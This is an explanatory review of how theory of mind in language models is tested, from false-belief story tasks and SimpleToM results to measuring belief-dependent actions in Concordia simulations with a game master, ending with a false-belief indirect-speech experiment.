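# Testing whether language models act on what others believe, using simulated social worlds

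## What it means to act on another's belief, and why asking questions is not enough

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict or respond to what they do. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. The review *At the heart of human communication* notes that research since then has concentrated on young children. In the early 2020s, researchers began to ask the same question about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. At first they gave a model a short story and asked it what a character believed. More recently they have placed the model in a simulated world as one of several characters, told it only what its character knows, and recorded what it does. The second method takes far more work, and the argument for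 using it depends on the flaws of the first.

### The false-belief task and its history with language models

The usual test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, in which a character misses a change in the world. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. A child is then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. A child who says "in the box" is answering from what she herself knows instead of what Sally believes. If Sally had watched the move, "in the box" would be correct, but the experimenter would learn very little from that answer, since a child could give it just by remembering where the marble was.

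Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket is a first-order belief because it is about the world. If Anne believes that Sally believes this, Anne has a second-order belief, which is a belief about somebody's belief. Beliefs can be nested further, and some tests go to the fourth level. Some papers also count the observer's own belief about Anne, which makes their numbers one higher.

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass such tests. In one of his stories, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves the cat to a box, and John returns. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a 98% probability as the continuation of "John thinks that the cat is in the". Its successor, GPT-4, solved 75% of Kosinski's tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*). Kosinski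 argued that either the models had theory of mind or the tests had never measured it in people.

Ullman (2023) replied within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, which kept the stories but changed small details. When he made the containers transparent, so that John could see the cat when he entered the room, GPT-3.5 still gave a 94% probability that John would think the cat was in the basket, its old location. When he asked about Mark, who had moved the cat himself, the model gave the basket 99%. In another story, about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", one extra space before a sentence changed which food the model named. Ullman suspected that GPT-3.5 had met many Sally-and-Anne stories in its training text and had picked up their usual ending, in which the person looks where the object is not. He also argued that a few such failures should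 outweigh many successes, just as a machine that answers a hundred small multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261 should not be credited with 99% of multiplication.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and its particular mistakes are weak evidence about current models, but the difficulty behind the dispute remains. Companies keep training their models on new text, and Hu and colleagues point out that published test items can end up in it, so a model can appear to improve while working just as before. They also note that an altered story may demand skills besides theory of mind, and a model may fail because it lacks those. Ullman himself allowed that some of the failures he found could come from a poor grasp of the scene. More stories of the same kind will not resolve this, because a model could still answer correctly from recall, or incorrectly because it misunderstood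 a physical detail such as a box being made of glass.

### Two conditions on a valid test

Psychologists had already found a version of this problem in tests for humans. Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, reviewed the classic tests and concluded that most do not require the participant to represent anyone else's mental state. They proposed two criteria. The first, non-merging, requires the test to keep the participant's own mental state distinct from the other person's. If both believe the keys are on the sofa, the answer "on the sofa" could come from either belief. The second, mentalizing, requires that no simpler process, such as a learned association, be enough to produce the right answer. For people, the false-belief task meets both criteria, according to the summary of their review in *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety*.

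It is much less clear that the task is a valid test for a language model that reads the whole story. A child in the laboratory has seen different things from Sally. The model has no viewpoint of its own, because its input combines what Sally saw, what Anne saw and what the narrator added in one text. According to *Doing Things with Words* (2025), when the model names a character's belief, an experimenter can therefore hardly tell whether it worked out that character's view or drew on its access to the whole story.

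*FANToM* (2023), a test built from conversations that some characters leave and rejoin, argues that non-merging does hold, because the model reads everything and so differs from a character on the part that character missed. It is true that a model that simply reports the facts will get Sally's belief wrong where she missed something. But the model knows everything the characters know, so the test can never put it in the ordinary position of dealing with someone who knows more than it does. The model also has no view of its own to set aside, only a text that already contains the words "Sally puts the marble in the basket".

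The mentalizing criterion is also unreliable, because models can rely on wording. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (June 2026) examined Olmo2 13b, the model whose results had fitted mentalizing best. Late in training, its accuracy fell suddenly on the passages that should have been easiest, where the character knows everything the reader knows and the text states the belief outright. The study attributes this to over-reliance on words such as "thinks". In false-belief stories, "thinks" often signals that the character is wrong, so a model that has learned this association will do well on those stories but make mistakes when the character is right.

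### Reporting a belief and acting on it

Even if a better test removed all these faults and a model could reliably say what Sally believes, we still wouldn't know whether the model uses that belief when choosing what to do. Reporting another agent's belief means stating it when asked, while acting on it means choosing an action that fits it. In people the two usually go together, so testers have rarely needed to test them separately.

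Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a language model that can predict another agent's behaviour can't be assumed to adapt its own behaviour to that agent. They call the first ability literal theory of mind and the second functional theory of mind, and say that most benchmarks measure only the first. Their simplest demonstration is a hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner who plays the same move every time. A win scores 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measure play by regret, which is the score of the best possible policy minus the model's score. Against a partner who always plays rock, paper scores 1 point a round and random play scores 0 on average, so random play has an average regret of 1 per round.

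Meta's Llama-2 70B predicted its partner's next move correctly 96.8% of the time but played almost as if it could not, with a regret of 0.971 per round. If it had answered each of its own predictions with the winning move, its regret would have been 0.048. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, played very well, with a regret of 0.074, but predicted the partner's move only 63.7% of the time. These are open models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are surely out of date. The gap between predicting moves and playing well is harder to dismiss, because it appeared in both directions.

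These games are limited as tests of reasoning about belief, however, because the partner follows a habit and has no real belief to track. A small program that kept a table of past moves reached a regret of 0.083, far better than Llama-2, without representing the partner's mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since they define the ability by the problem it solves and not by how the agent solves it. By Quesque and Rossetti's standard, though, low regret in such a game does not rule out a simpler process.

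*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) also uses written stories, but these again involve belief. Each of its 1,147 stories has two sentences and avoids words like "sees" and "thinks". In one, a can of Pringles has moldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then chooses between two answers to each of three questions: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

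Nearly all the stronger models correctly answered that Mary was unaware of the mold, but many then predicted that she would report it. GPT-5 was right on 98.5% of the awareness questions, 64.4% of the behaviour questions and 40.0% of the judgments. GPT-4o was right on only 15.3% of the judgments, where guessing would give 50%. A score that far below chance means it consistently chose the answer that would be right if Mary knew what the reader knows. This is merging in Quesque and Rossetti's sense, and it happened even though GPT-4o had just correctly stated that Mary was unaware.

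Telling the models to think step by step helped only a little, raising GPT-4o's behaviour score from 49.5% to 62.8%. Reminding it of its own answer to the awareness question raised the score to 82.8%. The model therefore had the information but often did not use it unprompted. *Mind Your Theory*, by Wagner, Alon and colleagues, divides theory of mind into two steps, first deciding whether the situation calls for thinking about minds and then drawing the correct inference. It finds that much of the work on language models skips the first step. A question such as "Is Mary aware of the mold?" removes the need for that step.

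*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) tested three smaller models on the same stories to see whether the gap arises because models lack an ability or because they have it but don't use it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both studies when the models received no reminders or other help.

| Model | Tested by | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
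|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gu and colleagues | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| o1-preview | Gu and colleagues | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5 | Gu and colleagues | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gu and colleagues | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Saxena and colleagues | 99.4 | 28.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Saxena and colleagues | 83.4 | 50.7 | 74.0 |
| GPT-oss-20B | Saxena and colleagues | 100.0 | 69.6 | 3.1 |

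Much of the gap in behaviour prediction could be closed. A reminder alone raised Llama's score from 28.9% to 63.2%, and brief extra training on a solved example brought it to 69.7%. Other help was less consistent. Showing Llama a solved example in the prompt raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgment score to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues conclude that these gains show ordinary testing understates what a model can achieve, but do not prove that the model had the knowledge all along. Their largest model has 20 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the gap persists in frontier models. The newest large model in either study is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the best models of late 2026 could score quite differently.

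The two rows for Llama-3.1-8B show that the size of the gap between awareness and behaviour is not a fixed property of the model. Both studies used the same stories and found a real gap, but it was about 50 points in one and 70 in the other. The second study took the answer the model rated most probable instead of having it write one out, and this may explain part of the difference.

### Measuring dependence on the other's belief

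SimpleToM's second question is still a question. The model predicts Mary's behaviour from outside the story and has nothing of its own to do there. There is also a weakness in the design that matters for everything that follows. In every story the character is unaware, so a model that answered "no" to every awareness question would score 100%. Gu and colleagues have a good reason for using only false beliefs, the one given above for Sally: when a character's belief is true, knowing the facts is enough. But a true belief makes an excellent comparison. What an experimenter wants to know is whether the model's choice changes when the other's belief changes and nothing else does. For some action, and some proposition p that the other agent may or may not believe, that quantity is

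D = P(action | other believes p) − P(action | other believes not-p),

with the state of the world, the subject's knowledge of it and the subject's goals the same in both terms.

Suppose a model plays Anne, who knows the marble is in the box and wants Sally to find it. In one version, Sally was out when the marble moved and believes it is in the basket. In the other, she watched from the doorway and correctly believes it is in the box. The action measured is telling Sally where the marble is. With made-up numbers, if the model tells her in 80% of runs of the first version and 30% of runs of the second, the difference D is 50 percentage points. If it tells her in 80% of runs of both, D is zero. An experimenter who ran only the first version would see the right action 80% of the time in either case, and might well report a success even for a model that tells Sally just as often when she already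 knows.

Running both versions equally often shows that the second Anne does no better than chance. Telling is correct in the first version and unnecessary in the second, so average accuracy is ½[P₁ + (1 − P₂)], or ½(1 + D), where P₁ and P₂ are the rates of telling in the two versions. The first Anne scores 75% and the second 50%.

Riemer and colleagues similarly require that the best move in their games change with the partner. They check this by taking the best reply to one partner and playing it against others. Paper beats a partner who always plays rock, ties with one who always plays paper and loses to one who always plays scissors, giving regrets of 0, 1 and 2, an average of 1 per round. A task in which this average is zero cannot reveal adaptation, however good the model is. Likewise, if Anne should speak regardless of what Sally believes, a D of zero is correct and is not evidence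 of failure.

Holding everything else fixed is difficult. Anne cannot observe Sally's belief directly, so the two versions must differ in something Anne does observe, here whether Sally stood in the doorway. A model might produce the same D by responding to the doorway alone, using a rule such as "inform anyone who was absent". Anne's goal must be fixed too, because if she wants to keep the marble, she should tell Sally less often when Sally is mistaken, which should reverse the sign of D. Both probabilities are also estimates from repeated runs. For the made-up difference of 50 points, the 95% interval would be about 23 to 77 with 20 runs of each version, and about 38 to 62 with 100 runs of each.

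A simulated world suits this measurement because the experimenter decides what each character can observe. For example, the model playing Anne does not have to be shown Sally's side of the story. *Doing Things with Words* uses Concordia, a software library for such worlds, to run several versions of one narrative that differ in what the characters know.

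## How a simulated world with a game master works

Concordia takes its basic structure from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons. Each player says what their character tries to do. One person, the game master, keeps track of the world, decides the result of each attempt and tells the players what their characters see. In *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) gave these roles to language models, with ordinary code to help, and released Concordia as a library for other researchers to build on.

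Every character has its own memory, a list of English sentences, which makes the simulation useful for testing belief. If Bob's memory doesn't include the fact that his keys have moved, the model cannot use that fact when it writes Bob's next action. The same model can write Bob, Alice and the game master in turn because the program controls which sentences it sees each time.

### What an agent remembers

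Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, worked out the memory design that Concordia uses. They filled a small simulated town with 25 characters written by ChatGPT and kept a running list of everything each character perceived, in sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty". The full list soon grows too long to hand to the model. The program therefore scores every memory and passes on the highest-scoring ones that fit:

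score = recency + importance + relevance

The program rescales each term to run from 0 to 1. Before rescaling, recency shrinks by half a percent for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory, falling to about 89% after a day and 43% after a week. The model rates each new memory's importance from 1 to 10. For example, it gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8. Relevance is how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation, which the program computes from numerical representations of the two texts. From time to time the model also draws general conclusions, called reflections, from recent memories, and the program stores them in the same list.

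Characters in Park and colleagues' town could already hold false beliefs. Each character kept a record of places as it had last seen them, so the record could be out of date by the time the character returned.

The design is also vulnerable to memory errors. Park and colleagues found that failing to retrieve a relevant memory and embellishing one were among the most common errors characters made. "Alice put the keys in the drawer" is about as mundane as cleaning a room and would probably get a low importance score, yet a whole experiment may depend on it. If the sentence isn't retrieved, Alice may say nothing to Bob because she no longer has the location of the keys. An experimenter who sees only her silence could mistake it for a failure to consider what Bob believes.

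### The four sampling steps

Concordia puts modules called components between an agent's long-term memory and its actions. Each component prepares one piece of text for the next call to the model, such as who Alice is, what she is doing or what she plans to do. Some components are ordinary code. For example, a hunger component could count the calories an agent has eaten and turn the total into a sentence. The current texts of all the components make up the agent's working memory.

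Vezhnevets and colleagues describe a run as four kinds of sampling from a language model p. The sign ~ means that the model draws the text on the left according to the probabilities on the right, so the same input can give different outputs. An agent's action depends on its working memory alone:

aₜ ~ p( · | fᵃ(zₜ) )

Here zₜ is the set of component texts at time t, and fᵃ is a formatting function, which in the simplest case joins the texts. The action aₜ is a sentence such as "Alice makes breakfast". Long-term memory does not appear in the formula, so if none of Alice's components mentions that Bob was out, that fact cannot affect what she does, even if it is stored in her memory.

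Components get their text from memory in a separate step:

zⁱₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | fⁱ(zₜ, mₜ) )

Component i uses the agent's memory mₜ, which already includes any new observations, and the current texts of the other components. A planning component can therefore drop a plan that a new observation has made impossible.

The game master has a memory and components too, but these describe the world instead of a person. Vezhnevets and colleagues write z for them as well; using g instead keeps the two apart. When an agent attempts something, the game master produces an event statement, which says what actually happened:

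eₜ ~ p( · | fᵉ(gₜ), aₜ )

An attempt can fail at this point. The experimenter can have the program track certain facts exactly, such as how much money each agent has. Vezhnevets and colleagues call these grounded variables. If Alice tries to pay more than she has, the game master can refuse the payment and tell her so. The game master also has to decide what happens when two agents attempt conflicting actions.

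The game master then stores the event statement in its own memory, updates its components by the same rule as an agent, and writes an observation for each player i:

oⁱₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | fᵒ(gₜ₊₁) )

If the game master decides that a player did not observe the event, it sends that player nothing. The right-hand side of this formula, as printed, is the same for every player, although the observations have to differ. In the 2023 code, part of the difference comes from the function partial_state, which gives each player only the part of a component's text meant for them. For example, the component that tracks locations tells Bob where he is but not where Alice is. Other components can check after each event whether anyone besides the acting player saw it.

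### Moving the keys

An invented example shows how these steps produce a false belief. Alice and Bob share a flat. Bob leaves his keys in a bowl by the door and goes to the shop. Alice's components now show that she is in the hall, that Bob has gone out and that she wants to tidy up. The model uses this information to generate the action "Alice puts the keys in the desk drawer". The game master's components show that the keys are in the bowl and the drawer is unlocked, so it produces the event statement "Alice takes the keys from the bowl and puts them in the desk drawer". It then updates its record of where the keys are.

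The game master sends Alice an observation of what she has done. Bob is at the shop, so he receives nothing and his memory doesn't change. When he comes home, both receive an observation that he is back in the hall. Bob's components still record his keys as being in the bowl, and the model generates the action "Bob reaches into the bowl for his keys".

| Moment | Game master's record | Alice's memory | Bob's memory |
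|---|---|---|---|
| Bob goes out | Keys in bowl, Bob at shop | Keys in bowl, Bob has gone out | Keys in bowl |
| Alice moves the keys | Keys in drawer, Bob at shop | She put the keys in the drawer | No change |
| Bob comes home | Keys in drawer, Bob in hall | Bob is back | He is back in the hall |
| Bob reaches into the bowl | Keys in drawer, bowl empty | Bob looked in the bowl | The bowl is empty |

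Bob reaches for the bowl because he is acting on his own memory, so his reach is not evidence of theory of mind. It is still a useful check on the simulation, because if he went straight to the drawer, he would probably have received information he should not have. Alice is the character to test, in the moment between Bob's return and his reach for the bowl. She has no access to Bob's memory, so she has to combine two separate observations, that Bob went out and that she moved the keys afterwards, to realize that he needs to be told they have moved.

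In the comparison version, Bob stays in the hall while Alice moves the keys, and the game master sends him an observation of the move. D is the difference between the two versions in how often Alice tells Bob about the move.

An experimenter can also give Alice a component that prompts the model, before every action, to state what Bob believes. This may well raise D, but Alice no longer has to work out that Bob's belief matters, which is the first of Wagner and colleagues' two steps. The result would then describe the model together with the component.

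### The 2025 redesign

Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, rebuilt Concordia on a pattern common in video games. Everything that acts is now an entity, which is little more than a name and a set of components. A program called the engine makes two main calls on each entity, "observe" and "act". When the engine calls "act", any number of context components supply text, and exactly one acting component turns that text into a single action. An experimenter can therefore replace one component and keep the rest. For instance, if an agent keeps failing at a negotiation, replacing its planning component can show whether planning was the problem.

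The game master is an entity like any other, so an experimenter can rebuild it from components too. In 2023 it also ran the loop that determined who acted when. Separate engines can now do this, and the choice of engine matters for a belief test. Under the sequential engine, agents take turns, so Alice has finished moving the keys before Bob walks in. Under the simultaneous engine, they can both act in the same step. The game master would then have to decide whether Bob came in before or after the keys moved, which is the fact the experimenter wants to control. A third, asynchronous mode lets agents act at any time, as people do on social media.

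Components mix Python code with calls to a language model, and the designer chooses how much to leave to each. The game master can be free to make up whatever fits the story, or it can be held to strict rules by code. In a belief test, it makes sense for code to track where the keys and the people are, and to apply the rule that only people in the room see what happens there. The model can then write the prose around these facts without deciding them.

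How strict to be depends on the simulation's purpose. Vezhnevets and colleagues distinguish three purposes, adapting an older classification of role-playing games. A Dramatist wants a good story, a Simulationist wants a faithful model of some part of the real world, and an Evaluationist wants to compare AI systems fairly, with standard scenarios, clear measures of success and reproducible results. They argue that one scenario cannot serve all three equally well. For example, a Dramatist's game master might heighten the tension by giving the villain knowledge of later events, which would ruin a test of what the villain can work out. The experiments on belief are Evaluationist, and whether we can also learn anything about human society from them is a separate question.

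### One writer for every character

Before Concordia-style separation became common, many researchers had a single model write all the characters. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, measured how much difference this makes. Their models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, are several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison shows what goes wrong when the characters' information is not kept separate.

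One study ran the same social scenarios in three ways. In "script" mode, one model saw both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the whole conversation. In "agents" mode, a separate model call played each character, with only that character's information. In "mindreaders" mode, the characters still took turns, but each could see the other's goals and secrets. GPT-4 rated how far the characters had achieved their goals, from 0 to 10. Characters scored significantly higher overall in the script and mindreaders modes than in agents mode.

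Two of the scenarios show why. In one, two strangers at a party each have a list of friends and try to find a friend in common. When one model wrote both parts, the shared friend's name came up on average 13% of the way through the conversation, compared with 39% for separately informed agents. One scripted character asked a stranger whether he knew Jacob, the friend they shared. In the other, a buyer and a seller haggled over a price, and scripted pairs reached a deal in 94% of conversations, compared with 30% for separately informed pairs.

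Leaked information explains only part of that second gap. Mindreaders did about as well as scripts at finding the shared friend, which is consistent with a leak. But they did significantly worse at haggling, despite having the same access to the other side's goals, so something else helped the scripts there. Zhou and colleagues point to the scripts' overly agreeable style. When they trained GPT-3.5 further on its own scripts and then ran it as separate agents, it closed 93% of deals but hardly improved at finding the shared friend, where it still had to ask for information it lacked.

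Readers often cannot tell which method a study used. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code for Park and colleagues' simulated town to learn that one model generated the social interactions in the initial version. They recommend that every study publish a "simulation card" stating, among other things, how much of one another's information the agents can see.

Separate memories do not remove the problem entirely, because Concordia's game master still has access to all the facts. If it writes a minor character's lines, they can reflect facts that the character doesn't know, as in a script. In the example of the keys, Bob should therefore have his own memory even if nobody is testing him.

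### How the measurement can go wrong

Even when each character has a separate memory, a fact can reach the wrong character. If the game master mistakenly tells Bob about the move, he may come in and thank Alice for putting his keys away, and she then has no reason to tell him anything. The made-up rates of telling used earlier were 80% when the other person is mistaken and 30% when they know. If such a leak spoils one in five of the false-belief runs, and Alice behaves in those runs as she does when Bob knows, the 80% falls to 70% and D falls from 50 points to 40.

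The rule for who receives an observation also needs care. *Doing Things with Words* adds a component to Concordia that determines after each update whether an action affects one or more agents, and how. But an event can affect an agent who doesn't know about it. If someone secretly moves Bob's keys, Bob is affected, and a game master that informed everyone affected would tell him about the move.

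Strict rules can keep leaks very rare. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) describes a platform for nine-player games in which players hide their roles from one another. Across 11,724 decisions in 200 games, its checks found no hidden role in the actions that came through. If the decisions were independent, the true rate of leaks that the checks can detect would be below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. A program can search for hidden roles because they are a few fixed labels, but a list of forbidden words would not catch a sentence like "The drawer seems a little fuller than usual", which reveals where the keys are without mentioning them.

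The game master can also drop an event or invent one. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) simulated a neighbourhood whose households could decide to move away, and they wanted to measure departures. When they read the records by hand, they found that the environment had not carried out some of the decisions to move. They added an automatic check that every such decision took effect, repaired the program and repeated the affected runs. The settings they had chosen passed every check after three rounds of this.

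In the example of the keys, a game master that ignored one in five of Alice's attempts to tell Bob would lower the measured rates from 80% and 30% to 64% and 24%, and D would again be 40 points. The experimenter can easily correct for this by counting Alice's attempts, which the program records along with the event statement. Many studies, however, score final outcomes instead. In the contest described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), for example, a language model scored agents on outcomes that the game master had generated, so a mistake by the game master could directly affect the score.

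The wording of an observation can do more harm than either of these because it can raise D. If the game master writes "Bob, unaware of the change, heads for the bowl", Alice no longer has to infer what Bob believes, and an experimenter who looks only at her choices will see a success. A fixed list of actions can have a similar effect, since the option "tell Bob where the keys are" suggests that he may need telling. But both versions of the experiment can offer the same list, while a phrase such as "unaware of the change" appears only in the version where Bob is mistaken, so it adds directly to the difference.

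Small changes of wording can matter even when they reveal nothing. In another simulation by Liu and colleagues, players decided how much money to put into a shared pot. The researchers added a sentence to each player's description saying that the player disliked unequal outcomes, and tried 26 wordings of it. Half of the wordings moved contributions in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The result of a belief experiment that uses only one phrasing of "Bob has gone out" might likewise depend on that phrasing.

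Concordia's records help distinguish these faults from real failures of reasoning. Vezhnevets and colleagues propose in the 2023 paper that an auditor compare each action with the component texts that led to it. If the action is unreasonable given those texts, the fault lies with the language model; otherwise, it lies in what the components supplied. For example, if Alice says nothing although her working memory states that Bob was out, the model has failed the test. If her working memory never mentioned Bob's absence, her silence is not evidence of a failure of reasoning.

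### Restraining the game master

Two studies from 2026 limit what the game master can contribute. In one, *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) used Concordia to look for corruption in simulated governments of 21 to 28 institutions, such as a treasury and a parliament. A game master that tended to add dramatic events could easily have produced corruption by itself, so they made it "strictly reactive". It passes on messages, works out what follows from each action and updates the world, but it does not introduce corrupt events or alter the agents' decisions, and its prompt names no preferred outcome. The one exception is a consent check, which stops one agent from forcing another to act. When they tested a written code of conduct, they put it in the agents' memories and kept it out of the game master's prompt, because the game master might otherwise have enforced the code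 itself and made the agents appear to be following it.

A reactive game master still has influence. In a small set of runs, GPT-5 mini showed at least one serious breach of integrity in 7 of 8 under a highly centralised government and in 3 of 10 under one with more widely shared powers. S P and Kumaraguru say they cannot rule out that part of this difference comes from how the game master routes interactions, settles contested actions or arranges the agents' histories. The game master also chose who acted next by default. In the flat, that choice alone could decide whether Alice gets to speak before Bob reaches into the bowl.

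In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) leave less for the game master to decide by dividing the simulation into fixed scenes that follow the procedure of a laboratory experiment. They rebuilt three classic studies of how people change their attitudes. In one, a participant spends a long time turning pegs on a board and then agrees, for $5 or $200, to tell the next participant that it was fun. Each scene sets the place, the people present and the events. At the right moment, the program writes the experimenter's request, and even the participant's agreement, directly into the participant's memory, so every run in a given condition has the same turning points. In the example of the keys, the program would write "Bob has gone to the shop" into Alice's memory in the same words each time.

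At every step in the same study, the program asked the participant how enjoyable the task was, then left the question out of the participant's memory. This method suits belief tests well. An experimenter could ask Alice in the same way where Bob thinks his keys are, then watch what she does, without the question reminding her to consider Bob's belief. The precaution is worthwhile because such reminders helped GPT-4o a great deal in Gu and colleagues' stories.

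Even with fixed scenes, the simulated participants did not at first behave like the originals. Some treated the peg-turning as a meditation exercise and were not bored. In another experiment, where participants expected to have to eat a worm, those who had started the day in a library tended to act like researchers and object to the study's ethics. Matyas and colleagues adjusted the scenes until the behaviour settled, in one case by adding to participants' memories that they found the experimenter trustworthy. They report these changes and treat them as findings about unstated assumptions in the original experiments.

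Matyas and colleagues revised their simulation until three of their four kinds of participant reproduced the published results, so the match is weak evidence. This procedure would be a serious problem in a test of what a model can do. If an experimenter kept rewriting the flat until Alice told Bob about the keys, the result would show only that some version of the flat leads her to tell him.

Liu and colleagues avoid this by adjusting their world only in runs that leave out the rule they want to test. In those runs, they check that the actions they need can occur and that the result could rise or fall. Then they freeze the settings and run the comparison. In the flat, the experimenter could make all adjustments in runs where nobody moves the keys, checking that Alice and Bob talk to each other and that the game master carries out what they attempt. Only after that would the experimenter run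 the two versions that differ in what Bob saw.

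## A false-belief experiment in Concordia

Agnese Lombardi and Alessandro Lenci of the University of Pisa built a false-belief task inside Concordia and described it in *Doing Things with Words*. Two characters share a scene, one makes a remark, and the other has to decide how to respond. The right response depends on what the speaker means, which depends on what the speaker knows. Lombardi and Lenci ran 200 of these simulations and concluded that the model playing the listener did not use the speaker's beliefs. One comparison in their design could show this, but much of their evidence comes from versions in which a listener could respond correctly without considering the speaker's beliefs.

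### Indirect speech as a test of belief use

A guest who says "It's cold in here" may be asking the host to turn on the heater. Linguists call this an indirect speech act, because the guest makes a request by making a statement. Trott and Bergen (2018), in *Individual Differences in Mentalizing Capacity Predict Indirect Request Comprehension*, cite an experiment from 1981 in which more than 80% of the requests people produced were indirect in some way.

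Understanding such a remark seems to require theory of mind. *I don't Believe they Reason about Beliefs* (Lenci, 2024) starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's definition of meaning. A speaker means p if she intends her listener to think p, to recognize that intention, and to think p mainly because he recognizes it. A listener who works out these intentions is reasoning about the speaker's mind.

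Listeners can often skip the reasoning. Lenci points out that "Could you pass me the salt?" is such a common way to ask for salt that listeners can take it as a request by default. Trott and Bergen call such requests conventional. "It's cold in here" is non-conventional because it doesn't have the form of a request or mention the heater. Even non-conventional requests may not always depend on theory of mind. In one study that Trott and Bergen cite, children with autism had trouble with ironic remarks but understood both kinds of indirect request.

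An experimenter can make a remark's meaning depend on what the speaker knows by adding an obstacle. Suppose the heater is broken. If the speaker doesn't know this, "It's cold in here" may well be a request to turn it on, but if she does, it is more likely to be a complaint. Trott and Bergen gave 42 people eight short passages of this kind. The reader always learned about the obstacle, and the story showed whether the speaker knew about it too, for instance by placing her in or out of the room at the time. The reader then chose between two paraphrases, one a request and the other literal.

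People chose the request 76% of the time when the speaker was unaware of the obstacle and 30% of the time when she was aware of it, so their dependence on the speaker's belief, D, was 46 percentage points. In a second group of 78 people, the rates were 71% and 29%, a difference of 42 points. Those in the second group who were better at explaining the characters' thoughts in a Hemingway story showed a larger difference, which is evidence that the task draws on theory of mind in people.

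Still, the first group was right only 73% of the time, if the request counts as correct when the speaker is unaware and the literal remark when she is aware. Only 7 of the 42 people answered according to the speaker's knowledge in every passage, and about a fifth showed no effect or a reversed one. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, since each person read only four passages of each kind.

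Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, gave similar passages to people and GPT-3 and asked whether the speaker was making a request. GPT-3 favoured "yes" every time, so it was right on exactly half of the passages. People were right on 62%, which was not a statistically significant difference. But people's answers depended on whether the speaker knew about the obstacle, and GPT-3's choices did not. If the two kinds of passage were equally common, D was about 24 points for people and zero for GPT-3. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but the comparison shows how easily an accuracy score can hide whether answers depend on what the speaker believes.

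### Five versions of one scene

Lombardi and Lenci moved this design into Concordia and asked for an action instead of a paraphrase. They reason that each interpretation of a remark makes some actions sensible and others not. A listener who takes "Can you open the window?" as a request may open it, refuse, or suggest something else, while one who takes it as a question about the window will answer it. Asking for an action also avoids asking the model what the remark means, an answer it may have learned from its training text.

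Each simulation has a speaker and a listener. They share some information, and each also has a separate memory containing their goals, location, beliefs and randomly chosen personality traits. The scene ends with the speaker's remark, which may be an indirect request, suggestion, refusal or threat, or one of three kinds of irony: sarcasm, exaggeration or a rhetorical question. The speaker's knowledge can matter for irony too. To take an invented example, "Lovely weather for a picnic" is sarcastic if the speaker has seen the rain and sincere if she hasn't. Lombardi and Lenci took some of the requests from Trott and Bergen's materials and wrote all the other scenes themselves.

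In the main example, the speaker asks "Can you open the window?" but the handle is broken. The five versions of the scene, called tasks in the paper, differ in who knows about the handle and what the characters know about each other's knowledge.

| Task | Who knows the handle is broken | What the listener's memory includes about the speaker's knowledge | Expected reading | Expected action by the listener |
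|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listener only | Nothing | Request | Tell the speaker that the window can't be opened |
| 2 | Speaker only | Nothing | Request | Try to open the window |
| 3 | Both | Nothing | Request | Tell the speaker that the window can't be opened |
| 4 | Listener only | The speaker doesn't know | Request | Tell the speaker that the window can't be opened |
| 5 | Both | The speaker knows | Literal question | Respond to the literal question |

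Task 5 is the only version in which the listener should take the remark literally. Both people know the handle is broken, and each knows that the other knows, so an ordinary request to open the window would be strange. Lombardi and Lenci expect the speaker to mean "I want to know if the window can be opened despite the broken handle". In Task 3 both people also know about the handle, but the listener doesn't know whether the speaker does, so the expected action is the same as in Task 1.

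Lombardi and Lenci classify Tasks 1 to 3 as tests of first-order beliefs and Tasks 4 and 5 as tests of second-order beliefs. Their example of a second-order belief is "Mark knows that Kyle knows that the window is broken", so they count the listener's own belief as well as the speaker's. If we count only beliefs the listener must attribute to someone else, as in the story of Sally and the marble, Tasks 4 and 5 are first-order tests, and Tasks 1 to 3 don't require the listener to attribute a belief to anyone.

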